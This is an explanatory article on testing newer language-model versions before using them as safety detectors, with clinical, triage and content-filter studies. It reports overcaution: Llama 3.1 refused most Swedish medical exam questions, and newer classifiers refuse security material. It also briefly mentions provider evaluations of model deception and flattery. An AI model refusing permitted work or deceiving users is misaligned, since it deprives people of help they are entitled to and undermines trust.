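# Do newer language models detect safety problems better? Testing an upgrade before relying on it

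## What a safety detector is and what a model upgrade changes

A safety detector is a language model, together with its prompt, settings and output rules, that flags safety problems in one kind of material. The material might be hospital letters with wrong drug doses, messages from patients in crisis, social network posts or changes to source code. The organisation that runs the detector (the deployer) usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and providers replace their models quickly. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four generations between July and November 2026: GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

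After each release, the deployer has to decide whether the detector should use the new model. The deployer often has good reason to switch, since newer versions tend to score higher on general tests and some cost less. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price one fifth below that of Fable 5.1. Many detectors improve after an upgrade, but some get worse at the specific task the deployer needs them for, and the deployer can't tell this from the price or the general scores.

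### The parts of a detector

Suppose a hospital uses a detector to check discharge letters for medication errors. Five parts determine whether it flags a letter. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that turn the input text into a reply. The prompt is the standing instruction, which in this case tells the model to look for dosing errors and answer FLAG or OK. The settings, sent with each request, control things like randomness (the "temperature") and how much the model reasons before it answers (the "effort"). The output parser is the hospital's own code, which reads the reply and records a flag or no flag. The threshold is how much evidence the detector needs before it flags a letter. A deployer can set it as a number, for example by flagging every letter where the model gives the word FLAG a probability above 0.3. More often nobody sets it, and the threshold is how sure the model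 has to be before it writes FLAG.

An upgrade replaces the weights. If the hospital changes only the model's name in its requests, the new version is a drop-in replacement. But the other four parts were fitted to the old weights, so each can stop working as it did before, even though nobody has changed it.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to treat a prompting technique that names a specific model as measured on that model, and to recheck it before using it on another. Developers used to write the first words of the model's answer themselves, so that the next word had to be a label such as FLAG. Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards reject such requests with an error, which is at least easy to notice.

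An upgrade can also change default settings without causing an error. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the deployer specifies otherwise, and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* points out that a request that omits the setting still succeeds after the switch. The change appears only in cost, speed and results. Other settings are no longer available. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, which a deployer would need to compute the probability of the word FLAG. A hospital therefore couldn't apply a threshold of 0.3 to that probability. It could ask the model to state a confidence score instead, but there is no reason to expect a score of 0.3 to mean what a probability of 0.3 meant with the old model.

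An upgrade probably does the most unnoticed damage in the parser. Claude Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error. *Claude Fable 5*, the model's page on Amazon's cloud service AWS, adds that the classifiers cover cybersecurity and biology. A parser that searches each reply for the word FLAG and counts everything else as clean would therefore record every refused case as clean. A detector that looks for software flaws would meet refusals on the very material it is meant to check. The parser would also record an empty reply as clean. Fable 5.2 can return one when the limit on reply length is tight, because the model's reasoning counts towards that limit and can use it up before any text appears.

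Refusals alone can greatly lower a model's score. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested 18 models on medical questions in Swedish. On questions from the Swedish doctors' exam, Meta's small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) scored 41.7%, and its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 6.4%. Llama 3.1 declined to answer 74% of the questions and advised the user to see a medical professional, and the benchmark counted refusals as wrong. If it had answered the other 26% as well as Llama 3 did, it would have scored about 11%, so refusals explain most of the fall, but not quite all of it.

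### Silent, chosen and forced changes

A snapshot is a version that the provider has fixed under one name, often a dated one such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. Which of the two a deployer uses largely determines how much warning they get of a version change.

If the hospital's software calls a model through an alias, the model can change unnoticed because the software itself stays the same. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, and recommends other models for production use. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that switch automatically to each new stable version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats this as a separate risk, because a product can pass its tests at release and degrade later with no visible change to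 its code. In a regulated setting, a large enough shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but can change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word, and it says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some differences are larger. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models read images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A detector that checks scanned letters could have improved that day even though its model name stayed the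 same.

An upgrade is easier to test when the deployer chooses to move from one snapshot to another, because both versions are available and it can take as long as it likes to run the same material through each. Anthropic describes the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 as mostly drop-in, but it lists four changes that can break a customer's code and asks customers to repeat their effort tests on their own evaluations.

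Providers also retire old versions, which forces customers to switch. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. In June 2026 OpenAI set 11 December as the shutdown date for its GPT-5 and o3 snapshots. It named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for the main model in each line, so detectors built on two rather different models would end up on the same one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would retire the model on 30 November.

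On some cloud platforms, a forced upgrade can happen without the customer noticing. Microsoft lets customers of Azure Government, its cloud service for US public bodies, switch when a new default version appears, switch when the current version expires, or opt out. If they opt out, the deployment returns errors once the model retires. On its wider platform, Microsoft automatically upgrades several standard deployment types when a model retires. It does this region by region, and may do so before customers in a region can get the new version separately. A hospital group with deployments in two regions could therefore run two versions of its detector for a while, and one of its sites might have had no chance to test the new version locally.

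### Measuring the change

Suppose the hospital tests both versions on 1,000 letters, of which 50 contain a medication error. The old version catches 45 of the errors and raises 95 false alarms. The new one catches 40 and raises 19.

| Measure | What it counts | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of the 50 real problems that the detector flags | 90.0% | 80.0% |
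| Missed problems | Real problems that it does not flag | 5 | 10 |
| False alarm rate | Share of the 950 problem-free letters that it flags | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Specificity | Share of the problem-free letters that it leaves alone | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that point to a real problem | 32.1% (45 of 140) | 67.8% (40 of 59) |
| Accuracy | Share of all 1,000 letters that it gets right | 90.0% | 97.1% |

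By accuracy the new version wins easily. It also misses twice as many errors. Accuracy hides this because it is a weighted average of the other measures:

accuracy = (share of cases with a problem × sensitivity) + (share without × specificity)

Only 5% of the letters contain an error, so accuracy is 0.05 times sensitivity plus 0.95 times specificity. The new version's ten-point loss in sensitivity lowers its accuracy by half a point, while its eight-point gain in specificity raises it by 7.6 points. A detector that never flagged anything would miss all 50 errors but still score 95.0% on these letters, better than the old version. If half the letters in the test set had errors, the old version would be more accurate than the new one, by 90% to 89%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing how common problems were in the test.

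Precision depends on that share too. Its rise from 32% to 68% helps the pharmacist who reads the flags, who now has 59 letters to check instead of 140. Whether 76 fewer false alarms are worth five more missed errors depends on how much harm each does, which the table doesn't measure. We also can't tell from the counts why the new version flags fewer letters. It may have a stricter threshold, or it may have become worse at telling bad letters from good ones, and these two problems need different remedies.

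A 2023 test of GPT-4 shows how badly a one-sided test can mislead. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked the model whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, it labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. But because every number was prime, the test measured only sensitivity, and a model that answered "yes" to everything would have had a perfect score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist then at Princeton, suggested that GPT-4 may never have been checking for primes and that only its default answer had changed from "yes" to "no". Even so, a deployer who relied on the "yes" answers would have had a broken detector in June, and the explanation would matter mostly for deciding how to fix it.

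### Two meanings of "conservative"

People describe new versions as more conservative, and they mean two opposite things by it.

One is that the model flags less, reporting a problem only when it is fairly sure. The new version in the hospital example is conservative in this sense. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sees the same divide among the leading models it has tested, where some catch more problems and others report fewer but are right more often. A prompt can also make a model flag less. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this model finds more bugs than earlier ones, with higher recall and precision in the company's internal tests. Yet a customer whose review prompt contains a line such as "be conservative" may see recall fall after the upgrade. Earlier models followed that line loosely, whereas Opus 4.8 may follow it faithfully, find a bug, rate it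 below the stated bar and leave it out of the report. Anthropic suggests asking the model to report everything, with a confidence level and a severity for each finding, and filtering in a separate step. This is the provider's account of its own model, but the mechanism is plausible and a deployer can easily check it by deleting the line.

The other meaning is that the model warns more, by adding cautions, escalating to a human or refusing requests. Claude Fable 5 was conservative in this sense. AWS describes its refusal rates as materially higher than those of previous Claude models. For a crisis line, a version that escalates more messages will usually have higher sensitivity but also more false alarms. But a model that declines to read a message out of caution has not flagged it, so a version that warns more can catch fewer problems, much as Llama 3.1 did in the Swedish exam by sending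 its questioner to a doctor.

### What providers report about a new version

Much of what providers publish about safety concerns the model's own conduct. When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported substantially less misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, than in Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to the user and flattery. These results are useful for judging an assistant, but they do not measure whether the model notices a tenfold overdose in a letter that somebody else wrote. Opus 4.8's measured recall, for example, can drop under an old prompt despite the model's better conduct.

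General benchmarks are more informative, but imperfect. Moëll and colleagues found that generally stronger models mostly did better on Swedish medicine too, so a high overall ranking is some evidence in a new version's favour. One exception was Gemini 2.5, which ranked fourth on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human preferences, but eleventh on their benchmark. (They tested the cheaper Flash variant, which may explain part of the gap.) Average scores can also mislead. On their benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo beat the newer GPT-4.1 overall, 75.6% to 71.3%, although GPT-4.1 did better on the doctors' exam, 86.0% to 79.1%. The older model led because of a set of yes/no/maybe questions in which "yes" was too often the right answer, so newer models lost marks for being less inclined to answer "yes".

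Release notes rarely identify the tasks on which a new version performs worse. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved, but a deployer needs to know which ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that providers seldom disclose regressions (losses of performance on a task after a version change) or state whether a new version behaves compatibly with the old one. Providers could disclose more, but they could not say how a new version would perform for the hospital, because they have never seen its letters, prompt or parser.

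There is also no dependable shortcut yet for predicting which cases will go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several upgrades of the open Qwen and Llama models. It tested candidate signals such as the shift in the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same text, and found none that worked across all the upgrades. For now the deployer has to run its own cases through both versions and compare the answers.

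## Clinical safety tasks: what newer versions caught and missed

Researchers have run older and newer versions on the same cases in several clinical tasks. The newer version usually did better on average, but in nearly every study the older one did better on some kind of case. The studies vary in how closely they match a hospital's decision. Some compare a model with its direct successor. Others also move from a large model to a small one, so a difference in results could come from the size as easily as from the release.

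### Errors in radiology reports

*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 reports with 397 inserted errors between them and on 20 clean reports. Each model had to list every error. The four included GPT-4 and its direct successor, GPT-4o, both run through the ChatGPT website with the same prompt. GPT-4 caught 328 errors (83%) and GPT-4o caught 348 (88%). Neither raised a false alarm, but 20 clean reports are too few to measure a low false alarm rate.

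The difference between the two was not statistically significant after the study corrected for comparing several models (p = 0.34). A simple test of these two counts alone gives a p value of about 0.05. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o was better, and it does not show that the two were equally good.

Detection improved most for words wrongly left out of the report's conclusion or added to it, rising from 81% to 93% with GPT-4o. Detection of contradictions between the findings and the conclusion fell from 82% to 76%, but the test had only about 100 contradictions, so that drop could easily be chance. The breakdown by error type is also slightly unreliable, because multiplying each detection rate by the number of errors of that type gives GPT-4o a total of about 334 catches, not 348.

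In a later study, a newer OpenAI model seemed to do much worse. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made 1,024 faulty reports with one error each and gave them to both models "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples. GPT-4.1 noticed 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 noticed 54.0%. Anyone who sets that 66.5% beside GPT-4o's 88% might conclude that OpenAI's models had gone backwards. But the team tested no older version, and it used different kinds of error:

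| Kind of error | Example | Caught by GPT-4.1 (of 256) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic inconsistency | Conclusion reports a growing cancer, findings a stable one | 79% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | Urgent scan advised after a normal result | 78% |
| Wrong place in the body | Lesion moved from the right side of the brain to the left | 68% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% |

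The studies' results probably differ mostly because they tested different kinds of errors. Both tested contradictions within a report, and GPT-4.1 caught 79% of these, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 82% for GPT-4. About two fifths of the errors that Salam and colleagues inserted were typing or number mistakes, which the later study left out. A quarter of the later study's errors were physical impossibilities, and without them GPT-4.1's overall detection rate rises to 75%.

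The remaining difference may come from how each team set the task. The earlier reports typically contained four errors each, so finding one was some reason to check for more. The later study required a yes-or-no verdict on a report with a single error. It also scored only faulty reports, so it gives no false alarm rate.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered many more releases, testing 44 models on 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. Three of the seven tasks were checks for faulty reports, and the others included grading how suspicious a lump was and drafting follow-up advice. For the 24 open-source models, the team averaged the seven task scores into a composite between 0 and 1 and grouped the models by release date.

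| Release period | Models | Mean composite score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 to July 2025 | 4 | 0.448 |
| August to September 2025 | 4 | 0.446 |
| November to December 2025 | 6 | 0.482 |
| February to March 2026 | 4 | 0.549 |
| April 2026 | 6 | 0.587 |

The April 2026 group scored significantly higher than each of the three 2025 groups, but scores varied widely within each period. Kimi K2.6, the best of the April models, scored 0.656, while the two weakest averaged about 0.54, barely above the best model in the oldest group (0.532). GLM-5, from an earlier period, beat four of the six April models.

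Direct successors improved unevenly too. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro at finding basic text errors, 55.9% to 53.2%. Gemini 3 Pro (76.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.0%) were both among the top three commercial models at finding contradictions between findings and conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not, so it must have scored below both. Each model ran only once per case, so some of these differences may be noise.

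Results varied more by hospital than by release date. On the contradictions task, the open-source models averaged 25% at one hospital, 66% at another and 85% at the third. A hospital therefore can't assume that a version that did well on another hospital's reports will do well on its own. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating a recent release date as a proxy for clinical performance, and advise hospitals to stay on one version and re-evaluate before each upgrade.

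### Patients in distress

The largest improvement between direct successors concerns people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, on the same tests. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update.

| Test | August version | October version |
| --- | --- | --- |
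| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The percentages are the share of replies that another language model judged to break none of OpenAI's rules. The first two tests exaggerate the change in everyday use, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. The self-harm tests already existed when that version came out, so nobody could have picked their cases to match its failures. Their gains of six to nine points are probably a better guide to everyday use. Even so, going from failing 73% of a hard test to failing 7% is a large improvement.

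These tests also measure the model's own conduct, so a reply can pass without showing that the model recognised the distress. Some scores fell, from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremist content and from 46% to 44% for accuracy on short factual questions.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) measured more directly how well models recognise a crisis. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with users who treat the AI as a companion. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several measures. "Crisis detection" covers recognising danger and responding to it properly, and "advice safety" covers avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to professionals.

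| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis detection, mental health | 8.03 | 8.59 | 8.95 |
| Crisis detection, companion | 8.91 | 9.39 | 9.53 |
| Advice safety, mental health | 9.79 | 9.53 | 9.28 |
| Advice safety, companion | 9.58 | 9.20 | 9.28 |

Scores in some conversations changed more than the averages show. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm writes in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. At the first message from a user with suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o scored 6.0 and GPT-5-mini 8.6. GPT-4o caught up only near the end, once the user had made the crisis explicit.

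Advice safety scores fell most in a conversation about panic attacks, from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. In another conversation, where a user tries to extract unsafe medical advice through guilt and emotional pressure, GPT-4o scored 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84.

GPT-5-mini spotted more crises than GPT-4o but also gave more advice that it should have left to a professional, so it would be misleading to call either model the more conservative one. If a crisis line uses the model only to alert its staff, it benefits from the additional crises spotted, and the extra advice hardly matters. Both changes matter if the model also talks to callers.

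Both newer models in the study belong to smaller tiers, so the results don't show what happens when a deployer moves from GPT-4o to the full-size GPT-5. If anything, the smaller size makes the better crisis detection more impressive, and it might partly explain the drop in advice safety. The scoring is a larger worry, because it came from a commercial product of the first author's company and no human experts checked it. The crisis scores are also not detection rates, because every model starts with a score of 10 in conversations that begin without a crisis, which raises the average.

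### Deciding who needs urgent care

MedSafe-Dx is a benchmark by Cortico, a Canadian clinic software company. It gives a model the symptoms and history of a synthetic patient and checks whether the model escalates the case, which means recommending action beyond routine care. A missed escalation is a serious case that the model leaves to routine care, and an over-escalation is a false alarm.

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)* cover the first release, from January 2026, which included 156 patients who needed escalation and 94 who did not. The table below counts an unusable answer on a serious case as a miss and shows how many misses were unusable answers.

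| Model | Missed (of 156) | Of these, unusable answers | Over-escalated (of 94) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 8 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 | 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 12 | 69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 16 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42 | 16 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 50 | 41 | 38 |

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, each newer model missed fewer serious cases and raised more false alarms, which is what a lower threshold for flagging would produce. But among OpenAI's small models, GPT-5 mini raised far fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4o mini and missed more patients, even excluding the unusable answers. So newer models don't always flag more, even within one company.

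The parser can greatly affect the results, as the Gemini rows show. Counting only usable answers, Gemini 3 Pro missed 9 serious cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 26, but Gemini 3 Pro's unusable answers made its total worse. A deployer who repaired the output format might have found the newer model much safer. This comparison also moves from a cheaper tier to a larger one.

Percentages from this release also need careful reading. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Case Breakdown Analysis* lists GPT-4.1's 14 misses as 5.6% because it divides by all 250 patients, but they are 9.0% of the 156 serious cases.

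The labels had problems too. Clinicians who read the answers noticed that many of the supposed failures looked reasonable. Cortico then checked 150 cases against a reference that AI models had drafted, mostly from medical literature, and its labels disagreed with the reference on 37 of the 142 cases that the reference could settle. In October it published Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), with new rules and 900 new cases, 640 serious and 260 benign. GPT-5.2 had over-escalated 71% of benign cases in January, but on the new set it over-escalated 40%. Since the cases, labels and answer format had all changed, figures from the two releases can't be combined to show progress. Within the October release, the comparison is fair:

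| Model | Missed (of 640) | Over-escalated (of 260) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 (2.0%) | 105 (40.4%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21 (3.3%) | 77 (29.6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 (2.2%) | 71 (27.3%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 (2.0%) | 76 (29.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (5.9%) | 90 (34.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 (4.8%) | 79 (30.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 316 (49.4%) | 18 (6.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 109 (17.0%) | 60 (23.1%) |

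GPT-6 Astra raised 34 fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 and missed only one more serious case. A stricter threshold alone would normally have added more misses, so GPT-6 Astra was probably better at telling serious cases from benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised fewer false alarms than Sonnet 4.6 and also missed fewer serious cases. It used no reasoning tokens, while Sonnet 4.6 used about 957 per case, although the testers had set both models to medium effort. Llama 4 Maverick missed about a third as many patients as Llama 3.1, but it is also a far larger model.

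GPT-6 Astra scores 68.8 out of 100 on Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, and GPT-5.2 scores 60.9. A miss counts seven times as much as a false alarm in the scoring, a ratio Cortico calls provisional.

The number of patients missed can stay steady between model versions even when different patients are missed. GPT-5.2 missed 5 of the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11. Those 11 were most of each model's misses, so both had become very reliable on nearly everything else. Sonnet 5.5 missed 13 of 25 patients with a type of abnormally fast heartbeat, up from 6 for Sonnet 4.6. Misses on Ebola fell from 9 to at most 3.

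The test covers dozens of conditions, so a few are bound to get worse by chance. The pancreatic cancer result looks less likely to be due to chance than most, because GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Luna also did worse than GPT-5.2, missing 9 and 7, but the small GPT-5.4 mini missed only 4. A clinic that sees many patients with suspected pancreatic cancer should at least test for this decline before it upgrades.

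There are reasons to doubt the exact rankings. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra helped build the October release and may benefit because its judgements resemble their own. Cortico also set aside ambiguous cases, on which its audit had found more unsafe answers. Van Oyen (2026), who heads Cortico, discloses in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* that the company's own assistant for clinicians runs on GPT-5.6 Terra. Van Oyen also reports that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra each missed 14 serious cases, although answering all 900 cases cost $0.46 with Luna and $21.97 with Astra.

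We can conclude even less from smaller subgroups. Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, asked ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 to choose treatments for 23 patients with abnormal or cancerous cervical cells. On the seven cancer cases, the older model got five right (71%) and the newer one got three (43%). Two equally good models that erred independently would differ by at least two cases out of seven about 40% of the time, so this gap is weak evidence of a regression.

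One of the cancer cases also shows how a better model can lose a mark by following instructions. The researchers had told both models to rely on the German guidelines. ChatGPT-5 did so and set aside a newer study that the guidelines had not yet adopted. ChatGPT-4o ignored the instruction, used the study and chose the answer the experts wanted. Without that case, the score is four to three. On precancerous changes, ChatGPT-5 was ahead, with nine out of 11 right against eight, but that difference also proves little.

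### Flags for the wrong reason

A model can flag the right patient for the wrong reason. In the October release of MedSafe-Dx, GPT-6 Astra did this in 11.7% of the serious cases, escalating them for a danger the benchmark does not accept, and GPT-5.2 did so in 13.6%. The benchmark does not count these cases as misses, but a doctor who followed the stated reason might order the wrong test.

This problem can be much larger in medication reviews. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in north-west England and had an expert clinician judge the results. The model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and raised no problem for 83.1% of those who had none. But it both identified all the problems and proposed the right action for only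 46.9% of patients. Failures from misjudging the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by about six to one.

The study didn't compare versions. The model's sensitivity was already 100%, so a newer model can't improve on it. But half of the reviews were wrong in some way, and a test that recorded only whether the model raised a flag would miss any progress on those.

An upgrade can also add flags that have nothing to do with the patient's condition. In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the same tests they had given GPT-4o. They repeated each of 500 emergency cases with 32 different social and demographic labels, without changing the medical facts. Under several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for GPT-4o in comparable groups. If some of those patients did need an assessment,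 a test of sensitivity alone would count the extra flags as an improvement, even though they were triggered by the label rather than the symptoms.

GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers added one invented medical detail to an ordinary case. It accepted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A hospital that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for checking records, and changed nothing else, could therefore have expected more invented details to get through. When the researchers added a prompt designed to prevent this error, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%.

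## Content filters and graders across versions

Online platforms often screen messages with a guard model, a model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Graders score what people or other models have written, as the language models that marked the crisis replies did. An upgrade can change how strict either kind of model is, and comparisons of successive versions have found both large gains and large losses.

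### From Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. It reads text and images and answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for the kinds of harm it found. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company describes it as a drop-in replacement for two Llama Guard 3 models, one for text and one for images. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* (2025) reproduces Meta's comparison, which used an internal test set of model responses. Meta published the new model's scores and the changes, from which the old scores follow:

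| Test | Sensitivity (recall) | False alarm rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 65% → 69% | 14% → 11% | 53% → 61% |
| Multilingual | 45% → 43% | 4% → 3% | 51% → 51% |
| Single-image | 31% → 41% | 9% → 9% | 30% → 38% |
| Multi-image | 41% → 61% | 10% → 9% | 35% → 52% |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

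In English, Llama Guard 4 caught more unsafe responses than the earlier version and had fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for flagging responses would have increased both rates, so the new version was probably better at telling safe from unsafe text. In the multilingual test, which covered seven languages including German, Hindi and Thai, both rates fell slightly. A higher threshold would have this effect, but changes of one or two points could also be noise.

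The single-image gain looks real, but part of the multi-image gain is due to Llama Guard 3 accepting only one image. Meta gave it the last one.

Meta says the new version matches or exceeds the old one overall. A German forum that upgraded on that basis could still lose a little of its already low sensitivity, since Llama Guard 4 missed 57% of the unsafe responses in the multilingual test. The averages also give equal weight to 13 kinds of harm, from violent crime to election misinformation, so they don't show how well the filter would work for a platform that mostly deals with hate speech.

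### How much other tests caught

Llama Guard 4 did much worse in an outside test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. Llama Guard 4 missed 66.7% of the unsafe texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75.1%, the second-worst result. Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which has a third of Llama Guard 4's parameters, missed the fewest, at 16%.

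Harsh and colleagues call the low scorers dangerously conservative, meaning they flag less. But Qwen Guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, and it leads only if "controversial" counts as unsafe. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and sensitivity.

| Guard model | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
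| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25% | 7% |

Qwen Guard ranks first if its "controversial" label is counted as unsafe and tenth if it is counted as safe, a choice set by one line in the output parser. With the label counted as unsafe, it flags nearly half of the safe texts, which few platforms could tolerate. But the threshold doesn't explain all the differences between models. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen Guard raises about as many false alarms as gpt-oss-safeguard and catches nearly twice as many unsafe texts.

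Some of the remaining gap probably reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe texts came from a collection rated by an automated toxicity scorer, and the researchers counted any text scoring above 0.5 as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught over 80% of the violent and suicide-related texts but only 12% of the profane ones, and profanity isn't among the 14 hazards Meta trained it to find. It also caught only 21% of the threats, which is harder to explain this way because Meta's list does include threats. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as classifying text against a policy that the deployer provides, so its score also depends on how that policy is worded.

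The benchmark shows that a filter can improve on its maker's test and still miss most of what another organisation wants it to catch. The benchmark included no earlier version of Llama Guard, so we can't tell from it whether the upgrade helped.

### Wider coverage and losses on familiar risks

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several generations of guard models. They extracted rules from more than 150 real policies, such as platform guidelines and data protection law, and had language models write over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples. They tested 19 guard models and concluded that later versions in a series cover more kinds of risk but can get worse at detecting common ones.

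This conclusion rests on tests of Llama Guard 1 to 4 on 23 kinds of risk from Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, with F1 on misinformation rising from 0.045 to 0.692 and on cybersecurity from 0.472 to 0.797. There is less evidence of losses. F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4, while harassment and child sexual exploitation showed modest or uneven gains. The drop is a reason to test hate speech separately, but it is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

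The results for other domains give a stronger warning. These are F1 scores out of 100, and the Llama Guard 3 column is the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media (messaging) | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| Code generation | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 52.5 | 27.4 | 36.3 |
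| Education | 44.7 | 28.6 | 33.5 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| EU AI Act | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |

Llama Guard 4 beat Llama Guard 3 in ten of the study's twelve domains and subdomains, but its performance fell sharply on the two European laws. Llama Guard 2 beat Llama Guard 4 in nine of the twelve. A company that upgraded directly from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4 could have ended up with a worse filter for everything except social media.

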